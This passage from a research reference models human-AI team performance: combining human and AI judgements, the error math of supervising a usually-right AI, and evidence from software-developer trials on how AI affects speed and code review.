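where *r* = [log-odds of *h* − log-odds of *a*]/*k* − *k*/2, and Φ is the normal probability used in the previous section. The first square bracket is the share of cases left to the person. The final term is the share on which the rule follows the AI and the AI is right.

Take a person who is right 75% of the time and can choose between two AI systems:

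| | AI's accuracy | Metacognitive sensitivity | Cases left to the person | AI's accuracy on those cases | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 70% | 0.90 | 41% | 38% | 85% |
| Second AI | 80% | 0.60 | 18% | 71% | 81% |

The first AI is less accurate than both the second AI and the person, but it makes a better partner because it would mostly be wrong in the cases where its confidence is low. When the second AI has low confidence, it is still nearly as accurate as the person, so handing those cases to the person gains little.

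Li and Steyvers checked their predictions on the photographs from the image experiment in the previous section. Predicted and actual combined accuracy correlated at 0.92. They also found real pairings in which the less accurate partner gave the better result. But a formula chose between the answers, using each party's accuracy at each level of confidence, so the check doesn't show that people can use an AI's confidence as well. The model also assumes that the person's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, so it will overstate the gain when both fail on the same hard cases.

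Calibration still matters when a person chooses between their own answer and the AI's. If an AI reports 90% confidence on answers that are right only 70% of the time, a person who is 80% sure of a different answer will wrongly switch to the AI's. This error is often easy to fix, because a developer can compare stated confidence with past results and relabel the 90% answers as 70%. Relabelling can't improve metacognitive sensitivity, because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order of confidence. Developers usually have to change the AI to improve sensitivity.

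### Advice in a conversation

All these models treat advice as an answer or a probability, but people now question language models, give them background and argue with them. A conversation could reduce double counting, because the doctor can ask what the AI's opinion is based on. If it is based on the blood test she has already read, she knows not to count it again.

A conversation can also create overlap. If the doctor first types that she suspects pneumonia, the AI's reply may partly reflect her suspicion. When it agrees, she may mistake her own opinion for independent support. Overlap then depends on what she typed as well as her field, so it is unlikely to be as stable as Amin and colleagues suppose.

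Some recent models represent dialogue. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the person and the AI take turns proposing sets of possible answers and exchanging text messages before they learn the right answer. The paper assumes that the AI's messages come from a fixed language model, and it sets requirements only for the AI's answer sets. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a person who consults several AI systems, with limits on the number of rounds and the complexity of messages. The person needs one rule for what to ask and another for how to act afterwards. For example, she might ask every system the same question, then ask follow-up questions only of the one with the most promising answer.

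Other work studies when two parties who exchange messages will reach agreement. Classical results assume that both are perfect Bayesians. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers parties with limited computing power and describes an earlier protocol that lets them agree if they start from the same beliefs. According to *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), newer protocols replace the assumption of perfect rationality with weaker conditions on calibration, but the agreed beliefs are hard to turn into sets of answers that are guaranteed to avoid harm or achieve synergy. Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy, since a doctor and an AI can agree on the same misreading of a scan.

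These models set out rules for an exchange, but predicting how well a real doctor will perform also requires data on how doctors respond to what the AI writes. Guo and colleagues' 2025 method may be the easiest to extend, because it already works with free text such as radiologists' reports. Researchers could record a doctor's first judgement, the conversation and the final decision over many cases with known answers. They could then estimate how much useful information the conversation contained and how much of it the doctor used in the decision. In the trial that opened this reference, physicians could talk to GPT-5.4 but still failed to use many of its good suggestions.

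## Supervising a system that is usually right

When an AI works under supervision, its output stands unless a person steps in. Two numbers then describe the supervisor, the catch rate and the false override rate. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate:

team error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the AI's errors that the supervisor misses. The second covers right outputs that the supervisor changes to wrong ones.

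Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and the supervisor has a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2%. In 10,000 cases the AI makes 100 errors, of which the supervisor corrects 80 and misses 20. The supervisor also wrongly overrides 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. The team therefore makes 218 errors, a rate of 2.18%, which is more than twice the AI's rate alone.

### The break-even error rate

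Review lowers the number of errors only if the supervisor corrects more outputs than they spoil, so *ec* must exceed (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

For this supervisor, the break-even AI error rate is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. Review reduces errors if the AI is wrong more often than that and adds errors if it is wrong less often. The same formula gives the 77% limit on AI accuracy cited earlier for the knee radiologists.

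Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) ask whether a less reliable person should have the final decision over a more reliable system, as legal, moral and safety concerns usually require. Part of the answer depends on what each kind of error costs. If a missed error costs *K* times as much as a false override, review pays when

*e* > *f* / (*Kc* + *f*)

With *K* = 20, the break-even point falls from 2.4% to about 0.12%. If a false override counts as one unit of loss, the total loss over the 10,000 cases is 100 × 20 = 2,000 units for the AI alone and 20 × 20 + 198 = 598 with the supervisor. The saving of 1,402 units also has to cover the supervisor's time, so the time spent checking each case must be worth less than 0.14 units. Before that time is counted, review reduces the total loss if a missed error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false override.

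A supervisor can also check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the supervisor uses the AI's confidence scores to select 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, and these contain half of the AI's errors. Their error rate is 5%, above the break-even rate of 2.4%. Checking only these corrects 40 errors and spoils 19 right outputs, so the team makes 79 errors, fewer than the AI alone. But if a missed error costs 20 units, checking everything is still better, because selective checking leaves 60 AI errors and costs 1,219 units in total.

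*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes a similar scheme in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is final. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. But nobody reviews the cases where the AI proposes a single wrong answer, so the catch rate for those is zero.

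### Sensitivity and threshold

A supervisor can't choose to raise the catch rate without also raising the false override rate. Signal detection theory explains why. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the ranges overlap because some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. *Sensitivity* is the gap between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones, measured in standard deviations. The *decision threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor steps in, and lowering it raises both rates. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) notes that researchers can use signal detection theory to measure accuracy and bias separately, for a person, a machine or both together.

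If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, then

sensitivity = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. The supervisor in the example has a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−2.05) = 2.90. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves the sensitivity the same. The next table shows the results for 10,000 cases and an AI error rate of 1%.

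| Threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | AI errors missed | Right outputs spoiled | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 6.8% | 8 | 674 | 682 | 834 |
| Medium | 80% | 2% | 20 | 198 | 218 | 598 |
| High | 45% | 0.13% | 55 | 12 | 67 | 1,112 |
| No review | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |

With the high threshold, the supervisor misses more than half of the AI's errors, but this is the only setting at which the team makes fewer errors than the AI alone. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a needless intervention, the medium threshold is the best of the four. An ideal supervisor steps in when the chance that the output is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + *K*), where *K* is how many times as bad a miss is as a needless intervention. This cutoff is 50% when the two are equally bad and about 5% when a miss is twenty times as bad.

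A supervisor who overrides many right outputs may be behaving sensibly, and in that case telling them to trust the AI more would make things worse. A hospital or a software company should first decide how bad a miss is, then compare the supervisor's threshold with the ideal one. The supervisor needs better tools or training only if sensitivity is the problem.

The theory treats every output as either right or wrong, but a treatment plan can be partly right. Parasuraman and colleagues propose their "fuzzy" version for events that are partly signal and partly noise. The theory also counts every intervention on a right output as a new error, but a supervisor can investigate before changing anything, which takes time and lowers the false override rate.

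Human-factors researchers applied this theory to supervision long before language models. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied people who work with automated alarms in cockpits, factories and power plants. They modelled the person and the alarm as two monitors of noisy channels whose noise is partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to best balance detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best setting for the pair, because how the person monitors depends on how often the alarm goes off and how much other work the person has.

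The best setting for an alarm working alone can be worse when an operator has to check the alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings come from a real fault. At a low threshold, the alarm detects 90 of the faults and gives 495 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it detects 64 faults and gives about 50 false alarms. If a missed fault is sixty times as bad as a false alarm, the low threshold is much better for the alarm alone. But if the operator has time to check only 300 alarms and picks them at random, they find about 46 real faults with the low threshold and all 64 detected faults with the high one. Similarly, when a coding agent asks for approval of risky steps more often, a user with limited time may stop fewer dangerous ones.

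### Why the catch rate changes

The break-even formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but even an ideal supervisor catches a smaller share of errors when they are rarer. With a sensitivity of 2.90 and *K* = 20, the ideal supervisor catches 81% of errors when the AI errs in 1% of cases and 54% when it errs in 0.1%. The supervisor steps in less readily when errors are rarer because a suspicious output is more likely to be right. The number of missed errors still falls, from about 19 to about 5 in 10,000 cases.

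People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the *low prevalence effect*. In simulated baggage screening, searchers missed considerably more guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did, mainly because they became less willing to report an ambiguous object. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The Influence of Visibility and Prevalence Rate on Visual Search*, note that most experiments on the effect used fully visible targets, while real targets are often partly hidden. A language model's errors are often hidden too, for instance in a plausible paragraph.

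People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff argue in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses disappear if they can correct their response. A short delay for withdrawing an approval might similarly help a supervisor, though not with an error that still looks right on reflection. The effect also depends on feedback. Searchers who learned after every trial whether they had been right missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%, but searchers without feedback showed no reliable difference. Supervisors of AI systems often get little feedback, so the effect size measured in baggage screening may not apply to them.

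Other tasks also lower the catch rate. The National Academies report describes a *multitasking effect*, in which people turn their attention to the other tasks that automation frees them to do. It also describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation is and the more functions it covers, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know to take over. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking. Explanations of what the AI is doing therefore help only once the supervisor is looking at it.

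In the model, skipping outputs and skimming them have different effects. A supervisor who skips half of the outputs at random halves the catch rate to 40% and the false override rate to 1%. The break-even point stays at 2.4% because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A supervisor who skims every output loses sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 2.90 to 2.0 and a miss counts as much as 20 false overrides, even the best threshold gives a catch rate of 58% and a false override rate of 3.6%, and the weighted total of errors roughly doubles, to about 1,200.

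The drop in attention varies in practice. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself, but some found the same mental workload as in manual driving. Using the same workload penalty for every task would therefore be hard to justify. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) chooses which cases to refer to a person based on that person's task load, which is more promising if one can measure how accuracy changes with load.

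The catch rate can also change over months. The hospital radiologists described earlier came to reject fewer of their program's flags, perhaps partly because they grew more complacent. Periods of manual work may reduce complacency. The National Academies report cites studies in which alternating between automated and manual control improved people's engagement, performance and skill retention.

### More automation

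The supervisor's job also depends on how much the AI does before the supervisor gets involved. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) compared *degrees of automation* in a meta-analysis that the National Academies report cites. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within a stage, for example, a system that acts unless the person objects has a higher degree than one that only suggests an action.

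The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments in which people worked with at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are opposite. When the automation worked, higher degrees went with better performance (an average correlation of 0.51 over 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, higher degrees went with worse performance (−0.34 over nine experiments). People also tended to be less aware of the situation at higher degrees (−0.29). Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further.

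*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides one of the clearest cases. Across its aids, a higher degree of automation was associated with better performance in routine work (correlation 0.91) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.82).

The trade-off looked much worse where systems went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay more aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and recommend leaving them some part in decisions if manual recovery matters. This is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis.

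These correlations give the direction of the effect but not its size. Onnasch and colleagues ranked two conditions as different only if the original experiment had found a significant difference, because few of the experiments reported effect sizes. A correlation of −0.34 therefore doesn't tell a designer how many more errors people will make. Nor is recovery after a complete breakdown the same as the catch rate. A person who takes over after a breakdown knows that something is wrong, whereas a supervisor must first notice a wrong output that looks like all the others. (Performance at a first, unexpected failure belongs to the section on unfamiliar conditions.)

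### Overriding a very reliable AI

Complacency lowers the catch rate, but experiments with very reliable decision aids also find that some people reject advice that is almost always right. *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome* describes an experiment in which some participants were told that an aid was 100% reliable, others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and the rest nothing. Those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically. Their median accuracy rose to 100%, and they took half as long and looked at half as many sources of information. In the other groups, people with the aid were less accurate than the aid because they trusted their own judgement more, even though it was worse.

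The people who knew the aid had even a small chance of error overrode too many of its correct suggestions. Those who expected no errors checked far less, so they would have had less information for detecting a mistake if the aid had made one.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. It found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Efficiency here means a team's performance relative to the best it could achieve, so accuracy can rise while efficiency falls. The data are from 2023, and the simple detection task is quite different from reviewing a language model's work.

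A 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey takes up the same problem. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites it as further evidence that people working with an AI more accurate than they are often do worse than the AI alone, and offers several reasons. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate the AI's accuracy even after seeing the statistics, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. These reasons can apply even to people who are paying attention, and they all imply a threshold for overriding the AI that is too low for such a reliable system, so better information about its accuracy should help only in part.

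In-Mind also suggests that an AI should report its confidence in categories such as low, medium and high, because people struggle to use exact probabilities. In the model, the supervisor could then use a different threshold for each category, accepting nearly all high-confidence outputs and questioning many low-confidence ones. The benefit depends on the AI's metacognitive sensitivity, described in the previous section.

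Reliable systems lead to both too little checking and too much overriding, but the evidence for each comes from a different kind of task. People who monitor a process that runs by itself can stop looking altogether, while people overrode good advice in experiments where they had to judge every case themselves. In the model, a change of threshold can't produce both errors, because it moves the two rates in the same direction. Someone who reviews a coding agent's work might make both, approving long changes unread and rewriting short ones that were fine.

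### Time to intervene

A supervisor who recognises an error after it has done its damage has not caught it. The National Academies committee proposed a measure of this kind for AI systems:

time ratio = time needed to resolve uncertainty / time available

The numerator is the time the AI takes to work out the situation, its own role or a new plan. The committee wanted designers to minimise the ratio and keep it "much less than 1.0". It argued that even confident, well-explained assessments from an AI are of little use to a team if they come too late.

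One can include the supervisor in the ratio by adding the time they need to notice a problem, understand it and act. If an AI takes 20 seconds to flag a fault, the supervisor needs another 30 seconds, and the damage is irreversible after 60, the ratio is 50/60 = 0.83. The AI (0.33) and the supervisor (0.5) would each appear to have time to spare if judged separately.

The ratio has to be well below 1 because the time needed to catch an error varies. Suppose a supervisor would catch 80% of errors with unlimited time. They typically need 30 seconds to catch one, but 20% of errors take more than a minute and 4% take more than two.

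| Time available | Ratio for a typical error | Share caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.0 | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 0.5 | 64% |
| 120 seconds | 0.25 | 77% |

The table assumes that slow errors are no harder to recognise than quick ones. If they are harder, the supervisor would miss many of them even without a time limit, so the limit would have a smaller effect than the table implies. The share also falls when one person supervises several agents, because two of them may need attention in the same minute.

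### What approval records show

An agent can give its supervisor more time by stopping to ask for permission before each risky step. This also produces a record of how often people approve and how often they interrupt. Such records are easy to collect in large numbers, but they contain little information about the catch rate. In the model,

intervention rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The supervisor at the start of this section would intervene in 0.80% + 1.98% = 2.78% of cases and approve the other 97.22%. A user who read nothing and stopped 2.78% of steps at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only 2.78% of errors, compared with 80% for the first supervisor.

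A very low intervention rate is more informative. People can't catch more errors than they make interventions, so the catch rate is at most the intervention rate divided by the error rate *e*. If an independent check shows that 1% of an agent's steps are wrong, and users stop only 0.2% of steps, they catch at most a fifth of the errors at that point. They may still find others later, for example when a program fails its tests.

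Changes over time are harder to interpret. As with the radiologists' flags, a rising approval rate may reflect well-earned trust or inattention, but it may also mean that the agent has improved. Experienced users may let an agent run without approving each step and interrupt it when they see a problem. Their interruptions would then be better evidence of their oversight than their approvals, although some would only mean that a user had changed their mind or wanted to add an instruction. The interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per session. If each decision is independent, a user who approves 99% of steps will interrupt about 63% of 100-step sessions.

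Measuring the catch rate itself requires knowing which steps were wrong. An organisation can have experts re-examine a random sample of approved steps, or it can seed errors and count how many the supervisors stop. If the agent is usually right, experts will find few errors in a random sample, so seeding takes less work. But it gives an accurate estimate only if supervisors meet seeded errors about as rarely as real ones. If 10% of the steps in a test contain a seeded error and 0.1% of real steps are wrong, the low prevalence effect suggests that the test will overestimate the catch rate. The section on safety evidence discusses how many errors are needed for a useful confidence interval.

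## Modelling work done in many steps

The models described so far predict how well a team does on a single decision. Writing a program or a report takes many decisions, and the later ones build on the earlier ones. Suppose a project has 30 steps and the AI gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, 0.98³⁰ = 55% of projects contain no error. With a supervisor who catches 80% of errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and 89% of projects have no uncorrected errors.

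The work needed to fix an error also depends on when someone finds it. If a mistake in step 3 of a 30-step task undermines everything after it, a supervisor who notices it immediately has one step to redo, while one who notices it at the end has 28. The finished work may be equally good in both cases, but a model of single decisions leaves out the difference in rework.

People also wait for each other. Suppose a reviewer can check 10 changes a day on average, and both the arrival of changes and the time each one needs vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to the end of review is

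days per change = 1 / (10 − changes arriving per day)

With 4.5 changes a day, each change takes 0.18 days, or about an hour and a half of an eight-hour day. With 9 changes a day, each takes a full day. Doubling the number of changes makes each one take more than five times as long, even though the reviewer works at the same speed. With 10 or more changes a day, the queue keeps growing.

### Simulating a network of tasks

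A *task-network simulation* represents errors, waiting and rework together. The modeller lists the steps in order, assigns each to a person or an AI, and gives it a range of durations, an error probability and a rule for what happens after an error. Each run simulates one project. At each step, the program randomly picks a duration and whether the work fails. Failed work goes back to an earlier step, and work waits if the person who must do the next step is busy. Thousands of runs give a distribution of completion times and errors.

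Researchers developed several methods of this kind before language models existed. One of the best tested is GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), which predicts how long an experienced user needs for a routine task. Operators are elementary actions, such as reading a line or pressing a key, and each has an estimated duration. In the simplest version, the predicted time is the sum of these durations, according to *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability*. A more complex version, CPM-GOMS, lets actions overlap and predicts the time from the *critical path*, the longest chain of actions in which each has to wait for the one before.

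*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) used CPM-GOMS to compare two workstations for telephone operators. The new workstation needed fewer keystrokes and filled its screen faster, so a simple calculation predicted that calls would take almost 20% less time. Gray and colleagues built their GOMS models from the manufacturer's specifications, without seeing any operator use the new workstation. The models predicted that the average call would instead take 0.63 seconds longer. In a field trial with real customers, the average call took 0.65 seconds longer once the operators had learned the new system.

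The simple calculation failed because operators type, read, listen and talk at the same time. If a customer takes four seconds to read out a card number while the operator spends three seconds typing it, saving a second of typing doesn't shorten the call. Likewise, an AI that speeds up a step off the critical path saves no time overall. GOMS works best for experts who do routine tasks and make few errors. It could estimate how long a clerk needs to check a standard form, but not how long an engineer needs to find a fault in unfamiliar code.

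According to the Army Research Laboratory's *ARL software integrates human factors into system design*, the US Army's IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool) helps the military decide what to buy by modelling how soldiers interact with planned equipment. Analysts enter the accuracy of each task as well as its time, and the consequences of doing it badly. IMPRINT also predicts mental workload. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) describes an option that separates visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor demands. An analyst could use it to find out whether a new display would give a tank commander too much to do at once.

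In *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams*, Langley and MacLellan apply the same idea to predict the speed and accuracy of teams whose AI members don't exist yet. They use an extension of *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between nodes. The nodes are tasks, the tokens are people or AI agents, and each link has a duration and a probability of success.

One of their examples is a game in which three characters each search for an orb and then meet at a tower before moving on. Suppose each search takes 10 or 20 minutes with equal probability. The average search takes 15 minutes, but the team has to wait for the slowest search, which takes 18.75 minutes on average. If an AI could finish one of the three searches instantly, the team's average wait would only fall to 17.5 minutes.

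In their other example, a player connects stations to transit lines and loses if too many passengers are waiting. The simulated AI connects stations, sometimes inefficiently, while the person improves the lines. The simulation predicts that the team will keep playing twice as long as a person alone. Langley and MacLellan don't compare this with results from real players, so the example doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

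### Workflows as trees

Task networks track time and errors, but they don't usually model how several opinions become one answer. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) models this for workflows with more than two members. Each member makes a prediction for every case. The members are the leaves of a tree, ordered by when they enter the workflow. Wherever two branches meet, a rule combines their predictions into one, until a single prediction remains.

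Suppose an expert, an assistant and an AI predict that a job will take 10, 20 and 30 days respectively, and their predictions are combined two at a time by taking a plain average. If the expert's and assistant's predictions are combined first, the result is 15, and averaging that with the AI's 30 gives 22.5. If the assistant's and AI's predictions are combined first, the result is 25, and averaging that with the expert's 10 gives 17.5. The order changes the answer because the last prediction to be added gets half the weight.

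Ferrario proves that, for weighted averages, one can change the tree and keep the same result by adjusting the weights. In the second tree, the result is again 22.5 if the expert has a weight of one quarter and the AI has twice the assistant's weight. The order of a workflow therefore matters mainly when people don't make this adjustment, for example when a manager gives equal weight to her own view and a summary of five other views.

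Ferrario also uses a stricter test than the synergy inequality, comparing the workflow with the best individual prediction on each case rather than with the member who is best on average. A workflow that always adopts one member's answer can't pass, because it never beats the best available answer. In the earlier digit codes for reliance patterns, a two-member team passes only if the number of 001 cases exceeds the total number of 010, 100 and 110 cases. The spinal X-ray team had 10 cases of 001 and 30 of the other three combined, so it fails, although it beat both of its members by more than 9 percentage points.

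No hospital could use this benchmark in place of the team, because it would have to know in advance who was right. A team that fails the test isn't necessarily bad, but the shortfall is still useful because it measures how much the team loses by not choosing the best available answer in each case. Ferrario recommends the test where errors on individual cases matter, as in medicine. The framework assumes that all members predict the same thing, and it leaves out time and rework. It therefore suits a chain of medical opinions better than a software project in which one member writes code and another tests it.

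### The review bottleneck

When AI speeds up one part of a project, the rest limits the overall gain. Let *p* be the share of the original time that the part takes and *s* the number of times faster it becomes. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole project when only part of it gets faster. Suppose writing takes 60% of a project's time and review takes 40%. If AI makes writing ten times faster and review is unchanged, the whole project goes 1/(0.4 + 0.06) = 2.2 times faster. Even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times faster. Dubach (2026), in a blog post, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. At 30%, the same tenfold gain would make the whole project 1.4 times faster.

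The calculation assumes that AI's work needs no more correction than a person's. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, and reviewers send back 10% of the work they check. The author redoes that part, and the reviewers again send back 10% of it. On average, the work goes through 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11 rounds. The first round takes 54 hours of writing and 36 of review, and rework raises these to 60 and 40. With AI, the first round takes 5.4 hours of writing and 36 of review. The total then depends on how much the reviewers send back:

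| Share sent back with AI | Writing (hours) | Review (hours) | Total (hours) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 51.4 | 59.1 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 9.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 72.0 | 82.8 | 1.2 |

Most of the extra time falls on the reviewers. The gain disappears when they send back about 59% of the work.

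These are averages, and individual projects vary. Suppose reviewers either accept a whole project or send all of it back. With AI, they send it back 30% of the time, so 70% of projects take 41 hours, 21% take 83, and 9% take 124 or more. The average is still 59 hours. Without AI, they send it back 10% of the time, so 90% of projects take 90 hours and 10% take at least 180. AI therefore makes the average project much faster but lowers the chance of missing a 100-hour deadline only from 10% to 9%.

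Evidence on how much extra rework AI causes is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In the model, raising the share of work sent back from 10% to 20% has about the same effect. The company study described below found no increase in rounds.

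### Trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours, on large programs they had worked on for years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models now several generations old.

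Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Before each task, the developers had estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and on average they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. After the trial, they believed AI had cut the time by 20%.

Amdahl's law can't produce a slowdown, because it assumes that AI adds no new steps. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. If AI saved 20 minutes of every 100 in the old steps, the new steps would have had to take 39 minutes to produce the observed 19% slowdown.

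Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their programs very well and the programs were large and had strict quality standards. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google that gave 96 engineers the same task. It estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval.

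METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Lower pay may also have discouraged some developers from taking part. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to report the time spent on each task. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak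 evidence" for the size of the change. Similar selection may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

These trials measured the time for single tasks, so they couldn't show what happens to reviewers when a whole company writes code faster. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging.

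By April 2026, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but this rise includes company-wide changes unrelated to AI. A more conservative comparison, which follows each developer and removes those changes, gives 1.46 times as many. The pull requests also became larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. However, AI use wasn't randomly assigned, and some of the study's other estimates are lower still. Adopting AI was associated with about 44% more pull requests in newer parts of the code but only 12% more in older parts, where the increase was not statistically significant. This fits METR's 2025 finding that AI didn't help on mature programs.

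The company's pull requests grew faster than its pool of reviewers, by a factor of 3.1 compared with 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7 times (3.1 × 21/39), not much more than the number of reviewers. If the company had kept the share at 39% while commenting on the same number of pull requests, it could have handled only 1.7 times as many in total. It handled 3.1 times as many by reviewing less thoroughly and relying on automated reviewers.

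The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. They also regard the company as a near-ideal setting for AI because it had unlimited access to tools and many new programs, so other companies may gain less.

Human review is also less common in some open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific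 contributors accounted for it.

### Too many free parameters

A common objection to task-network simulations is that they have enough adjustable numbers to fit almost any result. If each step has an average duration, a spread, an error probability, a catch rate and a rework rate, a network of 20 steps has 100 such numbers, which is too many to determine from ten completed projects.

Even the small rework model has this problem. The project takes 59 hours in total if AI writes ten times faster and has 30% of its work sent back, or if it writes 4.8 times faster and has 20% sent back. We can't tell from the total which description is right, but the two make different predictions about a better AI. If writing became instant and the share sent back stayed the same, the project would take 51 hours under the first description and 45 under the second.

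Modellers often fill gaps in the data with expert estimates, which can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI sped them up when it actually slowed them down, even after months of use. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts who made forecasts for the trial also expected a speed-up, predicting that AI would reduce completion time by 39% and 38% respectively. A simulation that used any of these estimates would have made the same error.

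Checks against independent data are rare, and their results vary. *Using IMPRINT to Guide Experimental Design with Simulated Task Environments* (Dye, 2015) modelled analysts who look for attacks on US Air Force networks. The first version of the model failed to predict performance in most cases. The study had only three subjects, so it is weak evidence about IMPRINT in general, but it shows that a detailed model of a task can still be wrong.

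The telephone study is the best counterexample, since its models made a surprising prediction that independent data confirmed. Some of its accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. The models underestimated call times by about 4% on both workstations, which hardly affected the predicted difference between them. The sample calls used to build the models differed from the real average by more than 20% for 6 of the 15 call types, but these errors largely averaged out. Predictions of the difference between two designs may therefore be more reliable than predictions of total time, at least for routine work.

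Even well-measured parameters can become outdated when people change the process. A model fitted to the software company before its mandate, assuming that people would keep reviewing 89% of pull requests, would have predicted growing queues. Instead, the company dropped human review for many changes. To predict that, a model needs a rule for what managers do when the queue gets too long.

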